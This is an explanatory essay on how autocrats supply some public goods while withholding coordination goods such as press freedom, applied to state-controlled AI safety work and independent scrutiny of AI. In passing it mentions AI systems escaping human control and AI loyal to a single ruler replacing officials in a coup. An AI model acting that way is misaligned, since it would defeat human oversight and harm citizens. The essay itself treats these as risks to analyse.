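# Coordination goods and control-oriented AI safety in autocracies

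## Two kinds of public good, and the question about AI safety

A coordination good is a public good that strongly affects how well a government's opponents can organise but has relatively little effect on economic growth. Press freedom and freedom of assembly are the standard examples. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs (2005) named these goods in *Development and Democracy*, where they tried to explain how China, Russia and other countries had prospered without becoming more democratic. They argued that an autocrat can withhold the few public goods an opposition most needs while still supplying the rest, such as clinics, buses and primary schools, which keep the economy running.

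AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, and it appears to include both kinds of public good. A ministry that orders developers to test their models and hand over the results gains control over a new technology. A newspaper or university laboratory that tests the same models and publishes the results gives the public a way to check the developer, and perhaps the ministry too. If Bueno de Mesquita and Downs are right about autocrats in general, autocratic governments should be willing to fund the ministry's tests and likely to obstruct the newspaper's.

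### Public goods, private goods and the people a ruler needs

Economists define a public good as non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can practicably keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* takes national defence as the model case, because Sally's protection does not reduce Bob's and she cannot deprive him of it. Food and housing have neither property and are private goods. Who pays for a good is irrelevant to the definition. The entry also points out that the boundary between public and private goods shifts with law and technology. A published scientific idea is a public good unless a patent restricts its use. Similarly, a discovery that an AI model is dangerous is available to everyone if it is published, but only to people with access if it stays in a regulator's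 locked files.

Political scientists who study how rulers stay in power use the two terms a little more loosely. For them, a private good is any benefit that a ruler can confine to chosen supporters. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) mentions personal protection from the law, business advantages, jobs for relatives and licence to be corrupt. Public goods are benefits that reach the whole society, including national security, public health and individual liberties. The paper still groups liberties with public health, and does not suggest that a ruler might want to supply one and withhold the other.

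The same four authors developed selectorate theory and set it out in full in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The theory assumes that leaders want above all to keep their jobs, and it describes any political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

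When Richard I of England died in April 1199, the selectorate that chose among three possible successors consisted of 197 barons and the pope. The Soviet selectorate included nearly the whole electorate, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. This gave the ruling elite a ready supply of replacements for disloyal supporters. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count only the Republican Guard and Hussein's own clan as his winning coalition. Democracies need far larger coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* puts the coalition at half the selectorate under a directly elected president and a quarter in a British-style parliament, where a prime minister can govern with half the voters in half the districts.

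A ruler with a small coalition leans on private rewards for a reason that is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on keeping supporters happy. Shared among 1,000 generals, officials and businessmen, it comes to $100,000 each, which is probably worth more to any of them than a better road. Shared among ten million voters it comes to $10 each, and the road starts to look like the better buy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write the ruler's bill as

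*pg + Wz*

where *g* is the quantity of public goods, *p* their price, *z* the private goods that each supporter receives and *W* the number of people in the winning coalition. Each extra supporter adds to the cost of private goods and nothing to the cost of public ones. Coalition size therefore works as the price of private goods, and a ruler with few supporters faces a low price.

Private rewards also tie supporters to the ruler. Someone who defects to a challenger will still have the roads, whoever wins, but may lose the contracts and bribes, because a new ruler can drop early backers once in office. In the theory, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is *W/S*, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. That chance is one in two if the coalition is half the selectorate, but one in 10,000 if the coalition is 1,000 people and the selectorate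 is ten million. Few people will risk a fortune on such odds, and the theorists call the resulting attachment to the ruler the loyalty norm.

Iraq is an example. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith recount that six days after Hussein became president in July 1979, he called the country's leading figures together and announced that he had discovered a plot. He read out 68 names, and each person had to leave the room while those who remained cheered. Of the 68, 22 were later executed.

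None of this depends on the ruler's character. *Building Blocks of Politics* (Ravid, 2021), an essay that explains the theory to general readers, begins with Leopold II. As king of the Belgians, he promoted wider voting rights and laws against child labour. In the same years, he ran the Congo through a private army, forced labour and mutilation. Unlike in Belgium, he answered to almost no one in the Congo except his own troops.

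*Power Tool or Dull Blade*, an assessment of the theory's use for autocracies, questions how much the terms "selectorate" and "winning coalition" can explain where formal institutions for transferring power are missing or matter little. This is a particular problem for China, where nobody outside the leadership can say with confidence how many people's support the general secretary needs, or who those people are. The terms may still be adequate for sorting public goods, since that requires only that the ruler answers to few people and fears many.

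### What makes something a coordination good

Even a ruler with a tiny coalition has reasons to supply some public goods. Healthy, mobile and literate people produce more, and the ruler can tax what they produce. But some public goods also create a problem for the ruler, because they help citizens find out what the government is doing and act together when they dislike it.

To win power, any opposition has to spread information, recruit and organise members, choose leaders and settle on a strategy. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs call this work "strategic coordination". Economic growth tends to make it easier, through cities, better communications and more schooling. Autocrats used to respond by suppressing public goods of all kinds, which damaged their economies. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs describe this as the usual pattern in much of Asia and Africa until the 1980s. Governments in China, Russia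 and Vietnam later learned to ration a much narrower set, made up of four kinds of good.

Political rights come first on their list, and cover free speech and the rights to organise and to demonstrate peacefully. The list also includes wider human rights: freedom from arbitrary arrest, including the right to have a court review one's detention; freedom from physical abuse; freedom from discrimination by religion, race, ethnicity or sex; and the right to travel at home and abroad. Press freedom, by which they mean diverse and largely unregulated media, lets scattered groups discover common interests. Access to higher education, including graduate training, gives people the skills to communicate and organise, and enlarges the pool of potential opposition leaders.

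Higher education fits this group least well. A government that wants engineers has an economic reason to supply it. A university place is also not a public good in the economist's sense, because a university can turn applicants away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an engineering degree as a private good and only the general benefits of an educated population as a public one.

The contrast is with what are here called general public goods, which raise welfare or output but give opponents little help in organising. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs give public transport, health care, primary education and national defence as examples. Withholding these hurts growth and angers the public. Supplying them carries little political danger: Fidel Castro improved Cuba's health care and Kim Jong Il's government pursued near-universal literacy, and neither loosened its hold on speech or the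 press. (North Korea is a poor advertisement for the idea that such a policy brings growth, but it does show how far a ruler can separate the two kinds of good.)

Both halves of the definition are matters of degree. Almost any public good helps an opposition somewhat. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith imagine a woman who wants to join a demonstration in the next town. She has to hear about it and get there, so a bus service helps her. The bus service still counts as a general public good, because cancelling it would reduce output a great deal for a modest gain in the ruler's security. Closing a newspaper brings a large gain in security at a smaller economic cost.

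The size of this difference is less settled than the definition suggests. In their later work, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that suppressing these goods, for example through censorship, hurts the economy, and that a ruler who lives on oil money or foreign aid can bear the loss more easily than one who lives on taxes. "Relatively little effect on growth" is therefore best read as less effect than roads and clinics have.

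Saving money does not explain the suppression either. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs note that coordination goods generally cost no more than other public goods and far less than defence or transport. They add that suppressing these goods can cost more than allowing them, once a government has paid for police, broadcast jamming and propaganda. Free speech and a free press are largely negative rights, meaning that the state has to leave people alone, though they may still need some state help, such as broadcasting licences or the translation of official documents into regional languages.

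The examples at the time were China pressuring Microsoft to block words such as "freedom" and "democracy" in its blogging software, and Vladimir Putin taking over Russia's national television networks. A study of about 150 countries accompanied these examples.

### The trouble with "core public goods"

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 paper, "core public goods" are freedom of assembly, a free press, free speech and transparent government, which they single out because these help people organise a revolution. Readers new to the literature will probably take the phrase to mean basic services such as clean water or vaccination, and so misread the finding that certain autocrats cut core public goods. It means that these autocrats restrict those freedoms and government transparency, not that they close clinics. In their companion paper on leaders' survival, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call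 much the same items "coordination goods" and credit the term to the work with Downs.

*The Logic of Political Survival* used the phrase earlier, with a slightly different meaning. Clarke and Stone (2006) quote the relevant passage in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, a statistical critique of the book. The core public goods there are civil liberties, political rights, transparency and peace. They are called core because nearly everyone wants them, whether or not they are useful to an opposition, which is why the list includes peace. The book's "general" public goods include education as a whole, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and Downs later distinguished primary schools from universities.

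Outside this group of authors, the meaning of the phrase changes further. The R Street Institute's *A Politics of Public Goods*, an essay on the American federal budget, uses "core" only for goods that closely fit the economist's definition. It therefore excludes roads, which can become congested or be tolled.

| Source | Its term | What the term covers | What it is set against |
|---|---|---|---|
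| *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) | Core public goods | Civil liberties, political rights, transparency, peace | Public health, education, social security, international trade |
| Bueno de Mesquita and Downs | Coordination goods | Political rights, wider human rights, press freedom, accessible higher education | Transport, health care, primary education, defence |
| Bueno de Mesquita and Smith | Core public goods | Free assembly, free speech, free press, transparent government | Other public goods, with no separate name |
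| R Street Institute | Core public goods | Clean air, defence, public statistics, basic research | Infrastructure, clean water, parks |

Defence is a core good in the last row but belongs with the ordinary services in the second. More recently, *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2024) lists "freedoms" separately from public goods, which at least avoids this confusion. "Coordination good" remains the clearest name because it describes the property the argument depends on.

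### AI safety, and a Chinese word with two meanings

"AI safety" covers several activities that different people do for different reasons. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the goals its designers intend. Testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, often by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce forbidden or harmful output. Security work protects models from theft and tampering. Incident reporting records failures so that others can learn from them. Oversight gives somebody outside the development team the power to inspect a system or stop its release. The harms that concern people in these fields range from bad medical advice to catastrophe. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large harm from misuse, for example in making weapons, or from systems that escape human control.

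Most of these activities can serve a state or its critics, depending on who does the work and who receives the results. Control-oriented AI safety is safety work whose results go to the state and increase its control over models, developers or users. Independent scrutiny is investigation of AI systems, companies or agencies by people who can choose what to examine and publish their findings without the state's permission. A university team that needs official clearance before it publishes is not independent in this sense. Neither term describes the quality of the work, since a government laboratory may employ the best testers in the country and an independent critic may be wrong. Democracies also do plenty of control-oriented work.

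A good deal of AI safety falls under neither heading. Research on a new training technique, for example, may make models more reliable without adding to the state's power or exposing anyone's mistakes. In the theory's terms, it looks like a general public good, so an autocrat should have no particular objection to it.

The Chinese language obscures some of these differences because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, so *rengong zhineng anquan* can be translated as either "AI safety" or "AI security". English readers tend to associate "AI safety" with accidents and misbehaving systems, and "AI security" with hackers and hostile states. A Chinese document about *anquan* may cover both, along with politically forbidden content, as China's binding rules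 for AI services do.

Rules against chatbots that criticise the Communist Party and rules against chatbots that help build weapons can both appear under *anquan*, sometimes in the same text. A rising number of Chinese documents on "AI safety" is therefore weak evidence of anything until someone has checked which dangers they address. It also matters who can see the test results.

### The argument in five premises

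Ravid has already applied selectorate theory to AI safety, though briefly, treating it as one of several long-term goods, along with carbon capture and pandemic preparation. Democracies normally supply more public goods than autocracies, but Ravid expects that advantage to disappear for long-term goods because elected leaders leave office too soon to gain from them. Ravid infers this from the theory, without data, and treats AI safety as a single good. Separating kinds of AI safety by how useful they are to people who want to check the state leads to a different argument, which has five premises.

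1. **Autocrats withhold coordination goods and supply other public goods.** This is the general claim of Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, and it describes a tendency to which there will be exceptions. It would be in trouble if autocrats starved both kinds of good alike, or if those who allowed a free press lasted just as long as those who did not.

2. **AI safety contains goods of both kinds.** Stopping a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent gives an opposition nothing to work with. A published investigation of a police face-recognition system might. The doubtful point is how often findings about AI really help people organise, since few crowds have ever gathered over a benchmark score.

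3. **Autocrats back the kind that gives them control.** Speeches about safety are poor evidence here; budgets, staff and enforced rules are better. Even good evidence would leave open whether autocracy is the cause, because elected governments also like to know what powerful companies are building.

4. **Autocrats suppress independent scrutiny of AI.** This is the easiest premise to overstate. A country may have few independent investigators because nobody funds them or because the field is young, and suppression requires that somebody is stopping them. A ruler may also put up with, or even welcome, criticism of private companies while punishing criticism of the state.

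5. **Without independent scrutiny, serious risks go unchecked.** Here the argument moves from politics to harm, and it could fail even if the other four premises hold. Official testers might find the same faults that outsiders would have found, and an autocrat has every reason to fear a system that escapes human control. The premise is most plausible for dangers that officials have a motive to overlook, such as failures in the state's own AI systems or in those of a company it favours.

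## Why a ruler withholds coordination goods

Allowing people to hold meetings costs a government little money, so a ruler who forbids them must expect to lose something if they take place. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tried to specify that loss in a formal model in their 2008 paper. The ruler in the model divides money between public goods and private rewards, and can lose power to a rival inside the system or to a revolt from outside it. The model explains why fear of revolt can make a ruler cut public goods, but it is less useful for explaining why the same ruler keeps some of them, such as clinics.

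### The ruler's budget

The ruler cannot spend more than the government takes in:

*R + N·r·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z*

The right side is the spending described in the previous section: public goods *g* at price *p*, plus private rewards *z* for each of *W* supporters. The left side is income, where *N* is the number of people in the country, *f(g)* is what each of them produces, and *r* is the share of it that the government takes in tax. *R* is free resources, meaning income that does not depend on citizens' work, such as oil rents or foreign aid.

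Public goods cost the government money but also raise the output it taxes. A ruler who cuts them saves *p* per unit but collects less tax, while free resources stay the same.

Banning meetings and closing newspapers protects a ruler from opponents, and it reduces his income less if he relies on oil rather than taxes. Suppose two rulers each have an income of 100 and get the same protection from these measures, which lower output and tax revenue by a tenth but leave oil income unchanged. The ruler who collects 90 in taxes and 10 from oil loses 9, while the one who collects 10 in taxes and 90 from oil loses 1.

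### A rival in the palace, a crowd in the square

The rival inside the system tries to buy off enough of the ruler's supporters to take over. The rival can promise them the whole first year's budget, but the loyalty norm weakens any promise about later years, when early backers may lose their places. Melnick and colleagues give the example of Fidel Castro's first cabinet in 1959, which lost two of its 21 ministers by the end of that year and four more in 1960. The sitting ruler therefore has to match only the discounted value of the rival's offer and can keep the rest of the money.

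Rulers have good reason to fear a coup by insiders. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a research survey by Egorov and Sonin (2026), reports an estimate that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers in office between 1945 and 2002. Robert Mugabe ruined Zimbabwe's economy but held power for 37 years because he kept paying the army and the elite.

A ruler is hostile to a free press because of the second threat, a revolt by people outside the coalition. In the model, these people may revolt to replace the system with one that has a larger coalition and therefore supplies more public goods. They weigh their chance of success, and how much better life would be afterwards, against the burden of taking part. If a palace rival were the only threat, a ruler with a small coalition would see a free press, like a road, as simply an inefficient way to reward supporters.

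The model in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) assumes that public goods such as freedom of speech, press and assembly have two opposing effects on revolt. They help rebels coordinate, which makes a revolt more likely to succeed, but they also make revolt less attractive, because people who already have these freedoms have less to gain. Because these effects are assumed, the model is not evidence that a free press helps people rebel.

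A simple model of revolt in Egorov and Sonin's survey makes the first assumption easier to believe. A revolt succeeds if the share of citizens who join it reaches some threshold, which measures the regime's strength. Citizens would rather join a successful revolt than stay at home, but would rather stay at home than join a failed one. If everyone knows that the threshold is 30%, two outcomes are equally stable. Either everyone joins or everyone stays at home, in each case because they expect the others to do the same. The regime is equally strong in both cases, and only people's expectations of one another differ. A newspaper report or a legal rally can change those expectations without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

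A large crowd can seldom defeat an army that is willing to shoot. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2022 paper quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak on this point and concludes that a revolt has little chance unless the ruler's own coalition at least stands aside. Protest can bring this about, as it did in 2019, when insiders in Algeria and Sudan removed Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Omar al-Bashir after weeks of demonstrations. The removals relieved the pressure from protesters and kept the insiders close to power. A ruler may therefore fear a free press even when no crowd could storm the palace, since a large enough crowd may persuade the generals to seek a new ruler.

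### When the ruler cuts and when the ruler gives way

Revolt is most likely when the ruler's coalition is medium-sized. A ruler with a tiny coalition supplies so few public goods that rebels could hardly organise. Under a very large coalition, people already have most of what they would be fighting for. Under a medium-sized one, people may have enough public goods to organise but still lack enough to have a reason to revolt.

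A ruler who sees a revolt coming can supply more public goods, so that people have less reason to revolt, or fewer, so that they are less able to. A modest increase can be the worst choice, since it may help people organise before it has done much to satisfy them. In a numerical example by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, revolt threatens rulers whose coalitions have between 39 and 662 members. The ruler's best response is to cut public goods if the coalition has 494 members or fewer, and to expand them if it is larger.

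The budget constraint may explain why the answer changes with the size of the coalition. Cutting public goods also makes life worse for the ruler's supporters, who may then consider backing a rival. The ruler has to compensate each of them privately, which is cheap for a coalition of 50 and expensive for one of 600. A ruler with 600 supporters also supplies plenty of public goods already, so he needs to add only a little more to satisfy everybody else.

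The figure of 494 depends on the values used in the example, so it should not be compared with any real country's coalition. The relative sizes are more interesting. Suppression is the better policy across nearly three quarters of the dangerous range, so even a ruler who answers to a fairly large group may prefer it. Free resources should extend that part of the range, because they reduce the tax loss that makes suppression expensive.

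Either choice can change the political system. According to the 2022 paper, a ruler who buys off the public may have to answer to a larger coalition, and one who buys the elite's protection may purge some of its members to pay the rest. Rulers also act on threats they anticipate, so a country may have no revolts because its ruler has already closed the newspapers.

### One public good is not enough

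The model has only one public good, *g*, which includes newspapers, buses and clinics. A ruler who cuts *g* to weaken the opposition therefore cuts clinics too. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs observed autocrats cutting some public goods while keeping others, but the formal model does not derive this behavior.

The newest version of the model, by Melnick and colleagues, moves further away from it. This version also has a single public good, which does nothing to help rebels organise. The public sees how much harm a revolt would bring it and rebels if the harm is small enough. More public goods make ordinary life more valuable, so people will put up with more before rebelling. The ruler therefore has two reasons to supply public goods: they please the coalition and make everyone else less likely to rebel. Melnick and colleagues call the result a bias towards public goods. It fades over a ruler's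 years in office as supporters become more secure and more willing to put down a revolt.

In this version, a free press poses no danger to the ruler, and a ruler who feared revolt would have reason to allow more press freedom. Suppression also carries no economic penalty, because the government's revenue does not depend on public goods. The paper's data analysis treats freedom of assembly separately, on the grounds that such goods are "relatively costless to provide", but the mathematics does not include this distinction.

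A ruler can withhold public goods selectively only if there are at least two of them. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a ruler supplies clinics, a general public good, and is deciding whether to allow a free press, a coordination good. If the press is free, the ruler has revenue of 85 after paying for the clinics and a 10% risk each year of losing power to a revolt. Under censorship, the risk is 4%. A ruler who falls loses everything, so the ruler compares the two options by multiplying the revenue from each by the chance of survival.

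| Situation | Free press | Censored press | Better for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship costs 3 in revenue | 85 × 0.90 = 76.5 | 82 × 0.96 = 78.7 | Withhold |
| Censorship costs 10 in revenue | 85 × 0.90 = 76.5 | 75 × 0.96 = 72.0 | Provide |
| Censorship costs 10, and the ruler also has 100 of free resources | 185 × 0.90 = 166.5 | 175 × 0.96 = 168.0 | Withhold |

With these risks, withholding is worthwhile when it costs less than 6.25% of revenue (the six-point fall in risk divided by the 96% chance of survival under censorship). The limit is 5.3 for a ruler with revenue of 85 and 11.6 for one with 185. If censoring would cost a ruler 10, it is worthwhile only when total revenue exceeds 160, which requires more than 75 in free resources.

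Closing the clinics fails the same test. Suppose it cost 20 in revenue, after counting the savings on doctors, and made organising only slightly harder, cutting the risk of revolt from 10% to 9%. The ruler would expect to keep 65 × 0.91, or 59.2, compared with 76.5 if the clinics stayed open. The ruler therefore keeps the clinics but may still close the newspapers, a pattern the single-good model could not produce.

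The example leaves out several things that could change the result. Oil makes the ruler's position more worth seizing. A free press gives the ruler honest information, which is a reason not to censor it. Rulers can also lose more than money. One who expects to be shot after a revolt might value survival as highly as another 100 of revenue, and would then censor even without oil. In this account, free resources make withholding more likely, but plenty of rulers will withhold coordination goods without them.

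The spoils of office can also protect a regime by holding its elite together. Egorov and Sonin imagine a group of politicians who can either fill the top job by lot or compete for it in an open election. An election would force them to promise all the spoils to voters, leaving the winner with only the satisfaction of holding office. If there are ten politicians and that satisfaction is worth 5, each prefers drawing lots as long as the spoils are worth more than 45. If the spoils fall below that, someone has a reason to break ranks. Egorov and Sonin's example is Mexico, where one-party rule gave way to competitive elections in the 1990s as oil prices collapsed.

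### AI income as a new kind of oil

Oil makes a ruler less dependent on citizens' work. Advanced AI might do the same on a larger scale, a prospect some writers call "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse that many political scientists see in oil states. One of the fuller versions of the argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about how people could lose control of their societies without a sudden takeover by machines.

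On this view, states have treated their citizens tolerably well partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. That need gave even autocrats a reason to build schools. The paper mentions South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later. If AI systems come to do most of the work, the government can fund itself from the profits they generate. It then has less reason to educate people, listen to them or leave them free to organise.

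In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's equation, income moves from *N·r·f(g)* to *R*. This matters even if the country becomes no richer. The ruler in the table with revenue of 85 would lose 10 of it through censorship, and so would allow a free press. If AI companies provided 60 of the 85, and censorship harmed only the part that comes from human work, the ruler would lose only about 3 and would withhold a free press.

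The same change would put the clinics at risk, a conclusion from the comparison with oil that Bueno de Mesquita and Downs did not draw. A ruler who no longer needs healthy, literate workers loses the economic reason to supply health care and primary schools. The ruler would still want to keep people content enough not to rebel, which might justify some spending on clinics but probably not on physics lessons. A government that lived on AI income might therefore neglect general public goods as well as coordination goods.

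AI could also shrink the coalition itself. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and that AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them. Human officials sometimes refuse orders, as South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024 (Forethought, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*). A ruler with obedient AI systems would have fewer people to pay. In the numerical example above, a fall in the coalition from 550 to 400 would be enough to make a ruler suppress instead of giving way.

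Whether any of this happens depends on who receives the income from AI. Governments can usually control the land that oil comes from, but AI income goes first to companies, which may be foreign and whose owners and engineers can bargain or leave. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given the industry more reason to seek influence over its regulators. An autocrat who taxes such companies heavily may have to bring their owners into the winning coalition. An autocracy with no AI industry of its own could fare worst, losing taxable jobs to AI systems whose profits go abroad. Its ruler would have less money and no new free resources.

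The loss of jobs is a forecast, and the same paper shows that current models differ widely on which occupations AI threatens. If people remain necessary to production, even in fewer kinds of work, *f(g)* still matters to the ruler.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that arguments of this kind leave out politics. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes changes that reinforce one another and hardly any that counteract them. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI because of what they believe is coming, much as depositors can make a sound bank fail because they expect it to. They might therefore act while the state still needs their work. This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which societies become dependent without resisting. But it is weaker for an autocracy, because the resistance Jedlička expects would need a press and the freedom to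 meet, and the ruler may have withheld both long before AI income arrives.

Sharing the proceeds would not necessarily solve the problem either. A government could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income, but *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that citizens would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them. A ruler who can stop the payments can use them to control people. Shares in AI companies might give citizens more independence if courts outside the ruler's control protected their ownership.

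The evidence behind the oil analogy is also disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that earlier studies mistook other differences between countries for an effect of oil, but Andersen and Ross have defended the link. Egorov and Sonin report that oil is associated with less media freedom in dictatorships but not in democracies. If AI income followed the same pattern, it would mainly help rulers who already had small coalitions and would do less to turn democracies into autocracies.

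No government yet depends on AI income as some depend on oil, so there is no direct evidence yet. The claim would look weak if autocracies came to draw a large share of their revenue from AI but kept expanding schools and tolerating the press as much as before. It would also look weak if AI profits yielded little tax revenue, or if governments found that their AI industries needed open universities and uncensored information to stay competitive. In that last case, AI income would depend on coordination goods and so would not be a free resource.

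### Would AI also make suppression cheaper?

Suppression has always needed many people to watch, read, report and arrest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. *Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that a state with advanced enough AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

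The most careful evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines records of local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition systems. Police bought more of the technology after unrest. Its effect on unrest was harder to measure, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. *AI-tocracy* therefore uses weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. Such weather led to less unrest in areas where police had already built up more facial-recognition capacity. AI bought by other branches of government had no such effect.

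Police agencies that bought more of these systems later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, as one would expect if the systems made suppression cheaper. The purchases also had an economic return. Two years after a company won its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, it was producing about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. The ruler's trade-off between control and growth may therefore be milder for this technology than for censorship, or may even disappear. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, and their evidence predates today's language models.

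Language models may also make other work easier, such as programming and reading. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users had ChatGPT debug code for a tool to monitor social media. The users also drafted promotional material that described sending the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. The case is good evidence that somebody wanted such a tool and found a chatbot useful in building it, but not that the tool worked.

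AI could make censorship more precise, so that it did less economic damage. Chinese censors were already selective before the current generation of AI. Egorov and Sonin cite research which found that they left criticism of the government alone and blocked information that would help people act together. If better filtering cut the economic loss from censorship from 10 to 5 in the earlier example, the ruler would be left with 80 × 0.96, or 76.8. That is slightly more than the 76.5 available with a free press, so the ruler would withhold press freedom.

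But AI could also make a free press less dangerous to the ruler. Suppose that facial recognition and automated monitoring cut the yearly risk of revolt to 5% with a free press and 3% with a censored one. Even if censorship cost only 3, the ruler would do better with a free press (80.8) than with a censored one (79.5). The ruler would then rely on surveillance instead of censorship to prevent revolt. People may not attend a legal meeting if they know that the police are recording every face, so the country might score better on press freedom while its citizens were no more able to organise.

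A ruler's opponents can also use AI to translate, write, plan and search official documents, and nobody yet knows which side gains more. The claim that AI makes suppression cheaper would be weakened if governments that adopted it kept hiring as many police and censors as before, or if later systems did not produce the drop in unrest that cameras in China apparently did. Stronger evidence against both claims would be an autocrat with large AI revenues and modern surveillance who still let newspapers investigate the government and let readers act on the findings.

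## How well the evidence supports the theory

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs tried to estimate how press freedom and civil liberties affect an autocratic government's survival, using records of about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. They estimated that allowing these freedoms cut the government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20%. That is a much larger effect than in the last section's invented example, where a free press raised a ruler's yearly risk of losing power from 4% to 10%. Supplying other public goods either made no difference to survival or improved it.

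If that is right, an autocrat who would otherwise have a 90% chance of lasting the year has only a 72 to 77% chance. The chance of lasting five years falls from 59% to between 19% and 26%. By the reasoning in the earlier example, a ruler would give up 15 to 20% of the government's revenue to avoid this, even without oil money.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs also found that autocrats suppressed coordination goods much more consistently than other public goods. Economies could grow under this suppression, except at the highest levels of income. The exception matters for the definition of a coordination good because it suggests that press freedom and other such goods may affect growth after all once a country is rich.

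These results come from a magazine essay that prints no tables and describes no method for separating cause from effect. A failing regime may loosen censorship because it is failing. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed Soviet controls on the press in the late 1980s, when the economy was already in trouble, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. A dataset would show press freedom increasing before the collapse, whether or not the freedom contributed to it. The finding that autocrats suppress civil liberties is also partly circular, because researchers often use political freedoms to decide which countries are autocracies.

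### Oil, aid and the threat of revolt

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith published a fuller test alongside their formal model. The model predicts that oil and foreign aid will reduce coordination goods where the ruler has a small coalition and faces a growing threat of revolt, and will make little difference elsewhere.

They built an index of coordination goods and asked what predicted a country's score five years later, controlling for its current score, coalition size, income and population. They treated the threat as growing if the combined number of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions was higher than five years before. The data cover 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. The table shows the change in the index associated with an additional 10% of GDP in oil exports or aid.

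| Income source and coalition | Threat growing | Threat falling |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, smallest coalitions | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Aid, smallest coalitions | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Oil, largest coalitions | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Aid, largest coalitions | −0.02 | −0.09 |

The left column fits the prediction well. Under a growing threat, oil or aid reduced coordination goods by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the systems with the smallest coalitions and had almost no effect in those with the largest. That is a modest drop. If scores followed a bell curve, it would move a country from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile.

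The right column supports the theory less well. The two figures for aid are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, as the theory predicts, but the figure for oil in small-coalition systems is statistically significant and no smaller than the figure to its left. The same is true when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith replace coalition size with a standard democracy score. They acknowledge that oil's effect persists without a growing threat, and put more weight on a joint test of oil and aid, which finds no significant effect. But when they use the democracy score, the joint test also finds a significant effect.

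Perhaps rulers with oil suppress newspapers all the time as a precaution, rather than waiting for riots. That would count against the claim that a rising threat triggers suppression, but it would not undermine premise 1.

Premise 1 also requires rulers to spare other public goods. The regressions provide little evidence on this point because the index contains only coordination goods. The relevant result is in an endnote, which reports without numbers that measures of health did not depend on free resources nearly as strongly as the index did.

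### What went into the index

Researchers cannot observe "the ability to organise" directly, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith averaged four things they could observe in 108 countries over two decades.

| Component | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House's civil liberties score | Whether outside raters think people are free to speak and organise | How much of the score simply reflects democracy |
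| Radios per 1,000 people | How many people broadcasts can reach | Whether the broadcasts carry anything except propaganda |
| Number of general strikes | Whether workers managed to act together | Whether the law allowed it, and whether workers elsewhere were unfree or just content |
| Whether an international dataset has the country's tax revenue | Whether the government reports its finances | Whether a gap means secrecy or a weak statistics office |

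General strikes cause an extra problem because they also count towards the measure of threat. A country with a wave of strikes scores higher on both measures, and when the wave passes, its score on coordination goods falls as though the ruler had cracked down. This would not explain why the fall should be larger in oil states, but it makes any fall harder to interpret. The civil liberties score is probably the best of the four components, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report similar results when they use it alone. None of the four measures higher education.

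Their measure of coalition size is cruder still, with only five possible values. A country gets one point each for having a non-military government, choosing its chief executive by some means other than heredity or a rigged vote, opening that job to a wide range of people, and having competitive parties. A civilian one-party state such as China, where the top job is not hereditary but voters have no say in filling it, would seem to earn two of the four points. That puts it midway between the smallest and largest coalitions, and the regressions imply that oil has less than half as much effect in the largest as in the smallest. Applying the small-coalition results to China therefore assumes that its coalition is small, which this measure does not support.

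### From newspapers to protests to the ruler's fall

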